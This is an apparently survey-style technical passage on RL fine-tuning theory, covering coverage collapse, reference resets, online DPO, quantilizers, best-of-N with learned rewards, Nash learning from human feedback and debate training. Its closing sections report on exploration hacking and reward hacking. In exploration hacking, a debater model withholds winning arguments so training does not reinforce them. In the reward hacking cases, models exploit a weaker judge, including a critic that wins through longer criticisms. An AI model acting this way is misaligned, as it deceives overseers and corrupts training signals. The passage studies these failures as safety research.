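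A KL penalty to the base model does not prevent the collapse, because the penalty must be weak for its optimum to have close to the maximum reward. In this problem, the optimum is within ε of that maximum only if the penalty coefficient β is at most about 2.2ε. At β = 0.02, cutting a response to a thousandth of its base probability changes its penalised reward by only 0.14. The penalised optimum has better coverage than the base model, so the coverage is lost during training, on the way to that optimum.

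The table applies the theorem's constants at a learning rate of 0.2.

| ε | Reward of second-best response | Learner's worst coverage, at least | Gradient steps, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 390 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 10 billion | 57 billion |

At ε = 0.01 the proved bound is vacuous, though its constants are conservative and the real path can be worse than the bound implies. At ε = 0.0001 the collapse in coverage is enormous, but the learner already earns a reward of about 0.9997 and has lost the ability to find the remaining 0.0003. Response coverage counts only exactly optimal responses, so it can collapse even when a user might notice no difference.

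In a more worrying numerical example with a wider gap, the best response had reward 1 and base probability 1/16, and the second-best had reward 0.8 and base probability 1/3. REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

The construction also depends on graded rewards. If rewards are only 0 and 1 and there is no penalty, an exact gradient step raises the logit of every correct response and lowers the logit of every wrong one, so the total probability of a correct response can only rise. The lost questions in the previous section's RLVR experiments must therefore have other causes, such as sampling noise or parameters shared between prompts.

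### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to make the latest policy the new reference at regular intervals. They call the scheme approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). Each round has two steps:

1. Set the reference to the current policy π_t. The target for the round is the optimum of the average reward minus β KL(π‖π_t), which is proportional to π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β).
2. Train the next policy to approximate this target, with any suitable algorithm.

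If the learner reaches every target exactly, its policy after t rounds is proportional to π_base(y) exp(t r(y)/β), and its reward is within β log(C_base)/t of the maximum. With C_base = 6 and β = 1, the gap is below 0.01 after about 180 rounds.

Coverage improves in every round. An exact round adds r(y)/β to the logit of y, whether y is common or rare, while a REINFORCE step scales the change by the current probability. In the construction with ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the probability of the best response rises from 17% to 25% after one round, 40% after ten and 69% after 50.

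A real learner only approximates each target. The main theorem allows for this, but the tolerance is strict. If T rounds all end within

1/(64 · C_base · T² · log(eT))

of their targets in KL, the final loss is at most β log(2C_base)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way also keeps at least half the base model's probability of an optimal response. With C_base = 6, β = 1 and a target loss of 0.01, T is 249 and the tolerance is about 6 × 10^-9 nats. "Most prompts" then means at least 80%. The theorem also assumes that every learner has full support, which top-p truncation would remove.

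In the numerical example above, APMD reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 gradient steps with a reset every 100 steps, and in 520 with a reset every 10 steps. REINFORCE took 14 times as long as the faster version, which is a large difference but not an exponential one.

### Which algorithms preserve coverage

The theorem does not specify how to solve each round, but Huang and colleagues prove that five simplified algorithms can. The table omits constants, logarithms, the reward scale and the model size, and C in it stands for C_base.

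| Algorithm | Method within a round | Samples | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Gradient ascent on one reweighted batch | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | The same objective with clipped rewards | C/ε³ | Not bounded in general |
| KimiPO | Fits log ratios to rewards minus their mean | C^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) | C^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) |
| KimiPO-Norm | Fits log ratios to rewards minus an estimated normaliser | C^(3/2)/ε⁴ | C/ε³ |
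| Rebel-OnPolicy | Fits differences between two responses | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |

All the results except those for PPO-Lite assume a softmax model whose logits are linear in fixed features of the whole response, and a reward linear in the same features. This describes a network in which training changes only the last layer. PPO-Lite allows other models, but assumes that the policy class contains every round's target and that some optimiser nearly solves each round's optimisation problem.

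In the analysis of PPO-NoClip, the strong penalty keeps the probability of every response within a round below e⁸ times its value at the start of the round. It also keeps the target's probability for each response below e⁴ times the learner's. The coefficient in the gradient inequality therefore stays bounded, so a small gradient again means the learner is close to the target.

PPO-Lite uses clipping for a different purpose, to limit how much a few large ratios can distort the estimate from a batch. The clipping range must be wide enough to leave the target unclipped, so it is determined by the penalty coefficient β. For rewards between −R and R, the range runs from exp(−2R/β) to exp(2R/β), or 0.14 to 7.4 at β = R. The usual upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a β of about 11R, although practical systems generally clip the ratios of individual tokens, while the theorem concerns complete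 responses.

The two Kimi variants follow the objective that Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used. The exact formula subtracts a normaliser from each reward. KimiPO uses the mean reward in place of the normaliser. This biases the result towards the old policy, so KimiPO needs a stronger penalty and more rounds. KimiPO-Norm estimates the normaliser from about 1/ε extra responses per prompt.

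These proofs do not cover PPO and GRPO as developers run them. The original GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group and uses token-level ratios. Developers also commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which is far too few to solve a round accurately, and DAPO has no KL penalty. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL both reset the reference policy periodically, but Wu and colleagues still found that ProRL lost more solvable questions than it gained.

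### Coverage that improves round by round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a second theory, which reaches a more optimistic conclusion without resets. It studies online DPO. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and the next policy minimises the DPO loss on the new pairs. The reference model in the loss is always the original base model.

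Let r_k be the distance between the learner's parameters and the target's after k rounds. The analysis shows that r_(k+1)² is at most proportional to C(r_k)/n, where n is the number of pairs per round and C(r) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under the two policies, and C(r) is at most e^(2r). A learner closer to the target therefore generates more informative data, which brings the next learner closer still.

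Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), the base model starts at distance 5, and each batch is large enough that the first round reduces the distance to 2.

| Round | Distance from target | Worst coverage at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1.03 |

With data from the base model alone, the same bound would require about 18,000 times as many samples as the first batch to reach 0.015, instead of three batches. Kim and colleagues also prove that any offline method can need a number of samples proportional to C(R)/ε² to come within distance ε, where R bounds the initial distance. Online DPO needs about R²/ε² or C(R) · log(R/ε), whichever is larger. Both methods depend on the initial coverage term C(R), but only the offline requirement multiplies it by 1/ε².

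In the theorem's usual setting, the batch size must be large enough for the first round to at least halve the maximum distance R. With half as many pairs per round, the first distance in the example would be 2.8 instead of 2, and the theorem would no longer guarantee progress.

### Why the two results are compatible

Huang and colleagues say that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse because it has the same solution as maximising the KL-penalised reward, while Kim and colleagues prove that it converges quickly. Most of the disagreement comes down to how completely the learner solves each round.

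Take the squared-loss version of online DPO that Huang and colleagues discuss. Let e(y) = β log(π(y)/π_base(y)) − r(y). The loss is the average of (e(y) − e(y′))² over pairs that the current policy has just written. With the sampling policy held fixed, the gradient of this loss is

4β · Cov(e, ∇log π),

and the gradient of the KL-penalised reward is −Cov(e, ∇log π). A single descent step on fresh pairs therefore points in exactly the same direction as a REINFORCE step. A learner that takes one small step per batch follows REINFORCE's path, including any collapse. If it instead minimises the loss completely, with unlimited data and a separate logit for each response, it reaches the optimum in one round, because no other policy has zero loss. Collapse is a property of the path, so sharing a solution with the penalised reward is not enough to cause it.

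Kim and colleagues assume exact minimisation in every round, which is easy in their setting because the DPO loss is convex for linear softmax policies. Their other assumptions keep the learner from collapsing. All candidate policies lie within a ball of radius R around the base model, so no response's probability can fall below e^(−2R) times its probability under the base model. For R = 5, that factor is about 0.000045.

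The target must also vary in every direction of the feature space, and the required batch size is inversely proportional to the smallest variance in any direction. This variance is tiny when the target is nearly deterministic. In Huang and colleagues' construction with ε = 0.01, the penalised optimum gives each poor response a probability of at most about 2 × 10^-22. Kim and colleagues' theorem would then require batches of more than 10^21 pairs, so it provides no useful guarantee for the problem on which REINFORCE fails.

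Kim and colleagues can remove the dependence on both coverage and this variance by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to make the comparisons informative. The learner then doesn't have to supply all its own coverage, and two rounds are enough. But computing that distribution requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is impractical for language.

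Common practice is to take only a few gradient steps per batch, which is closer to the setting where collapse can occur. Even so, Kim and colleagues report that on-policy DPO outperformed offline training in their alignment experiments and improved steadily from round to round.

### The price of resets

Kim and colleagues reject resets because the changes accumulate. As the number of exact rounds grows, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. If only one response has the highest reward, the policy becomes deterministic in the limit. This is a success for Huang and colleagues, who measure average reward, but a failure for Kim and colleagues, who want the learner to match a particular distribution.

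They offer two alternatives. The first keeps the base model as the reference. The second resets the reference but subtracts from the reward what the learner has already gained relative to the base model, so that no round counts the same reward twice. If the subtraction is at full strength and the fit is exact, both methods have the same solution. A developer can weaken the subtraction, but then some of the accumulation returns.

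Resets also weaken the protection against errors in the reward. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, one round can multiply a response's probability by at most e (about 2.7) and move the policy at most 1 nat from its reference. After 180 exact rounds, the limits relative to the original model grow to a factor of about 10^78 and 180 nats, so the penalty still limits each round but barely limits the total drift.

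If the reward is correct, the drift may be harmless. In the example with C_base = 6, a policy that keeps only the best response is just 1.8 nats from the base model. The danger comes from a response that a learned reward overrates. Suppose a bad response has base probability 10^-20 and a score of 1.1, while a good one has probability 0.5 and a score of 1. After one exact round at β = 1, the bad response is still far too rare to matter. After about 450 rounds, it is as likely as the good one, so the penalty no longer protects against it, although in practice the learner would probably never sample it.

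Even when the reward is correct, resets preserve coverage only for the responses it ranks highest. In the earlier three-response example, ten exact rounds at β = 1 lead to the optimal policy for β = 0.1, which almost never produces B. If a later stage rewards only B, the learner starts that stage with a response coverage of about 5,700, compared with 2.5 for the original model.

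## Bounded sampling, randomised equilibria and debate

When each trained policy becomes the reference for the next round of training, density ratios relative to the original model can grow very large. Some methods avoid this by leaving the base model unchanged and choosing among its samples, which caps the density ratio by construction.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such method while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. The method is meant to limit the damage when the utility function omits something people care about.

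Let γ(y) be the base probability of action y, and let S be the top fraction, so that γ(S) = q. (If the cutoff falls within an action, S includes only part of that action's probability.) The quantilizer gives each action in S the probability γ(y)/q and all others zero. For any hidden cost c(y) that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[c] = (1/q) · Σ_{y in S} γ(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_y γ(y)c(y) = E_γ[c]/q.

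Suppose the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 decisions, however wrong its utility function is. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1% by that utility function.

A KL limit gives no such protection. The quantilizer's reverse KL from its base is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats. A limit loose enough to allow the quantilizer would also allow the earlier policy, which has a KL of 4.3 nats and gives probability 0.1 to a response with reference probability 10^-20, even though that response could be the disaster.

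MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this cost guarantee. If a policy gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, it breaks the guarantee when all the hidden cost falls on that action. A safe policy must therefore keep every action's probability at or below 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer earns the most utility within this limit because it gives each action the maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches 1.

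The proof does not require the quantilizer to have full support. In the earlier three-response example, if C has the highest utility, a 0.1-quantilizer always answers C. The bound still holds because it limits only how far a probability can rise, not how far it can fall.

The guarantee is weak if the base distribution is unsafe. If the base causes disasters 2% of the time, the bound on the quantilizer's disaster rate at q = 0.01 is above 100%. Full support also gives harmful responses positive probability, so it does not by itself make a policy safe. The bound also requires the cost to be non-negative. Suppose 1% of actions do 99 units of unmodelled harm and the rest do one unit of unmodelled good. The base's average cost is zero, but a quantilizer that selects the harmful 1% has an average cost of 99.

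MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires the same risky action five times in a row, and the base takes this action 1% of the time. The base then causes the disaster once in ten billion sequences, but a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses each action separately might cause it every time, because the density ratios again multiply over steps. Quantilizing whole sequences instead of single actions would avoid this.

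### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward

Best-of-N also caps the density ratio, at N, because it can return a response y only if y appears among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N · π_ref(y). Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most N times the base policy's. With 100 samples, this matches the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer. If there are no ties, the returned response ranks on average at the 99.0th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

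The previous section assumed that best-of-N ranks responses by their true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what happens when it uses a learned reward with root-mean-square error ε under the base policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss against a comparison policy π is at most a constant times

R · C^π · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε,

once N exceeds a constant times C^π · log(R/ε). The first term reflects the risk that the samples include nothing as good as π's responses. The second follows from the change of measure used throughout the offline bounds, because a density ratio of at most N also keeps the coverage coefficient at or below N.

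The table evaluates this bound without constants, for R = 1, C^π = 5 and ε = 0.01.

| N | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 277 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reward model that wrongly gives the top score to one worthless response in 10,000 can have an error of only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns such a response about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

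With the best choice of N, the loss is of order ε^(2/3), ignoring other factors, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. The lower bound for all algorithms is of order √(C^π) · ε. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore requires a reward model about 32 times as accurate with best-of-N, compared with ten times as accurate with an optimal algorithm.

Best-of-N comes close to optimal if the comparison policy's largest density ratio is moderate. This is the case when answers are either right or wrong, because the base policy restricted to correct answers has the same ratio, 1/s, for all of them, where s is their total probability under the base policy. If s is 20%, the bound at 23 samples is about 0.06.

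### Pessimism at inference time

The number of samples in best-of-N controls both the amount of search and the exposure to reward errors. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative from Huang and colleagues, separates them by adding a χ² penalty with strength β. It aims to sample from the optimum for the learned reward r̂ under the pure χ² penalty described earlier. The algorithm draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate the threshold τ below which this optimum gives a response zero probability. It then goes through samples from the base, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂(y) − τ). If it accepts none, it returns one more sample from the base.

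The target's density ratio is at most 1 + R/β, however large N becomes. About R/β samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, and the loss then has the same three-term bound as for χPO, up to constants. For the values in the table, again ignoring constants, the best β is about 0.0045. The bound is then about 0.07 with roughly 2,200 samples, and more samples do not worsen it. Rejection sampling from the KL-regularised optimum could take about exp(R/β) samples instead of R/β, which at β = 0.1 means 22,000 instead of 10. As with χPO, the best β depends on C^π and ε, which a developer may not know.

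The experiments measured the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method used its best β.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
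| GEMMA-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The reported uncertainties are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other benchmarks, so only the GSM8K comparison shows a clear difference. The comparisons also favour the pessimistic method because they tune β but not N. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps are small because every answer is either right or wrong, a setting where best-of-N should already do well.

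### When the base model has already collapsed

All these bounds hold for any base model, but they limit risk only relative to that model. Suppose the original model causes a disaster once in a million responses, and a developer applies a 0.01-quantilizer to a trained version of it. After KL-regularised training with β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the trained model can give a response up to about 22,000 times its original probability. The quantilizer can multiply this by another 100, for a total factor of 2.2 million, which is too large to limit the disaster rate. Under the mixed χ² and KL penalty, the total factor is at most 1,100, so the disaster rate is at most 0.11%.

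Best-of-N inherits any coverage collapse from earlier training, though it does not cause collapse itself. In the example at the end of the previous section, repeated resets reduced the probability of B from 40% to about one in 5,700. Ten samples from the original model include B at least 99% of the time, but reaching 99% with the trained model takes about 26,000 samples. If the reward error under each model is 0.01, the second term of the best-of-N bound rises from 0.03 to 1.6. A search long enough to find B therefore also gives best-of-N many more chances to select a response that the reward model overrates. If the base model always gives the same response, neither best-of-N nor a quantilizer can change it.

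### Preferences that require a mixture

The cost and reward bounds discussed so far allow a deterministic policy, but some guarantees about human preferences do not. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) drop the Bradley-Terry assumption and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and people choose the response they prefer.

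The example has a population of three equal groups. The first always prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. Across the whole population, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

Every deterministic policy therefore loses to some response two times in three. A policy that chooses each response a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent:

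(1/3) · (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

Every other mixture loses to at least one of A, B and C. To avoid losing to A, a policy must choose C at least as often as B. To avoid losing to B, it must choose A at least as often as C, and to avoid losing to C, it must choose B at least as often as A. A policy can meet all three conditions only by choosing A, B and C with equal probability.

The guarantee holds only on average over the policy's random choices. Any particular response the policy produces would still lose to some other response two times in three. Randomness is unnecessary when one response beats or ties with every other, as the highest-reward response always does under the Bradley-Terry model.

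If the first group shrinks slightly, to 30.3% of the population, the equilibrium gives A and B about 34.8% each and C 30.3%. Munos and colleagues contrast this with maximising a Bradley-Terry reward, which always chooses B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. But they leave out the KL penalty. If the reference policy is uniform and the reward model is trained on uniformly sampled responses, the fitted rewards of responses adjacent in the reward ranking differ by only about 0.03. At β = 0.1, RLHF would choose B about 44% of the time, A 24% and C 32%, and would win 49% of comparisons against A. At β = 0.001, it would choose B almost always.

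### Reaching the mixture during training

Many algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches equilibrium. Suppose each new policy is the best response to the previous one. In the example with equal groups, C follows A, B follows C, and A follows B. The average approaches the uniform mixture, but every policy in the sequence is deterministic, and a developer normally deploys only one of them.

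Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the last policy converge. At each step, it mixes the current policy with the reference by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling. It then raises the probability of responses that tend to beat this mixture. The target is the equilibrium of a game in which both players pay a KL penalty with weight β. After T steps, the distance from this equilibrium satisfies

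KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

Like forward KL, this divergence would be infinite if the learner gave zero probability to any of the equilibrium's responses. At β = 0.1, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The constant does not depend on the smallest positive reference probability, which would make the bound useless for language. The speed of a related algorithm that Munos and colleagues discuss does depend on it.

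The equilibrium can still put most of its probability on a few responses, because the penalty guarantees each response only exp(−1/β) times its reference probability, the same floor as under IPO. The proof also assumes exact preferences and a separate probability for every response. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence of the last policy under a more realistic parametrisation. Its analysis suggests that simple self-play, which is equivalent to online IPO, may be unstable, so its algorithm adds proximal updates.

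In a summarisation experiment judged by PaLM 2, a model trained with Nash-MD against an opponent that included a small share of the reference policy beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. A model trained only against the fixed initial model beat that baseline 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that they used different learned models for the methods and did not tune each method for a fair comparison.

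### Why single-policy coverage is not enough

Huang and colleagues, who developed χPO, prove that no algorithm can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium for general preferences if the data are only guaranteed to cover the equilibrium policy well (single-policy coverage).

Suppose, for example, that the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often and never produces D. People are evenly split between any two of A, B and C. One of these three always beats D, while D always beats the other two. The response that beats D is an equilibrium because it also ties with the other two. Its coverage coefficient is only 3, but it can't be identified from the data because D never appears in them.

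Suppose the learner gives D probability d. In at least one of the three possible cases, the learner wins at most 1/3 + d/6 of comparisons against D. In every case, it wins only (1 − d)/2 of comparisons against the response that beats D. The best compromise is d = 1/4, but the learner still loses 62.5% of comparisons in the worst case. Giving D a reference probability of 10^-20 would not help, because D would still never appear in the data.

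This cannot happen under the Bradley-Terry model. If A, B and C tie with one another, they have equal rewards and must do equally well against D. For general preferences, the learner also needs information about the opponents that could beat its policy.

Huang and colleagues instead use a version of χPO that trains through repeated self-play. Its guarantee depends on a "local coverage" condition, which is stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than covering every policy. It is also much weaker than unilateral coverage, an earlier condition that requires the data to cover the equilibrium against every possible opponent.

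### Debate and the exploration assumption

Debate training is also a two-player game. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or a model of human judgement picks the winner, and the systems learn from the result. The hope is that honest argument is the best strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training for an AI research agent inside a company.

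The four main claims in their argument are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, that the system rarely makes mistakes at such an equilibrium, that its error rate stays low during deployment, and that the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. The first claim depends on exploration, because training may stall at a local equilibrium if neither debater has tried a better strategy.

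Buhl and colleagues focus on exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain highly rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep humans from learning about it. They therefore assume an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the models are not missing substantial reward by leaving strategies unexplored.

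Exact positivity does not provide this evidence, because a debater can give the winning argument positive probability and still almost never make it. Ordinary entropy collapse could have the same effect even if the debater is not trying to hide the argument. In both cases, the reward could level off as if training had reached the best strategy.

The evidence for this part of the safety case is thin. To show convergence, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that outputs look reasonable, but a collapsed policy could pass both checks. They cite a result that algorithms can efficiently find equilibria in related games with a small table of strategies, but acknowledge that debate is not such a game. They call their view that exploration hacking is the main failure mode "mostly a hunch".

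They also list several ways to look for missed strategies:

- train a model to predict the reward from further exploration;
- draw many samples from a trusted model to estimate what more exploration could find;
- hold one debater fixed and train the other against it, to see whether the fixed debater starts to lose;
- examine the network's internals for signs that exploration failed;
- build models that deliberately hack exploration, and test which countermeasures work.

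Repeated sampling is limited by practical support, as described earlier, because the trusted model may also almost never make the winning argument. Training one debater against a fixed opponent is informative only if the trained debater explores well. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods for examining model internals will be necessary. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust exploration guarantees, and they call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

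Better debate rules can strengthen the second claim without settling the first. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) replaces an earlier protocol's average-case guarantee with a worst-case guarantee for dominant strategies, which are best whatever the opponent does. A debater's best strategy then doesn't depend on how well its opponent has explored, but the debater still has to find that strategy.

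*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies this search directly. In its model, the debaters do not know the judge's rule and learn only from the judge's verdicts. On some problems, debaters who argue against each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate make only a constant number of mistakes. An opponent chooses arguments to win, and these may reveal little about the truth. Occasional misjudgements can also lead to more mistakes. For every constant d above 1, a learner can solve some problems with d mistakes when the judge is always right, but k misjudged debates on those problems force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to dk.

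Training experiments are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. One copy wrote solutions and another criticised them. On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Without the critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge and its accuracy fell, while debate kept accuracy near its peak for much longer.

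The gap to 77.3% shows that the same network could learn better solutions than it learned through debate. The experiment does not show whether missed strategies or errors by the judge explain the gap. Buhl and colleagues warn that more exploration helps only if the reward is reliable. Kenton and colleagues saw an example of this in preliminary runs, where the critic learned to write longer criticisms, which persuaded the judge, and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevented more detailed arguments that might have helped the judge.
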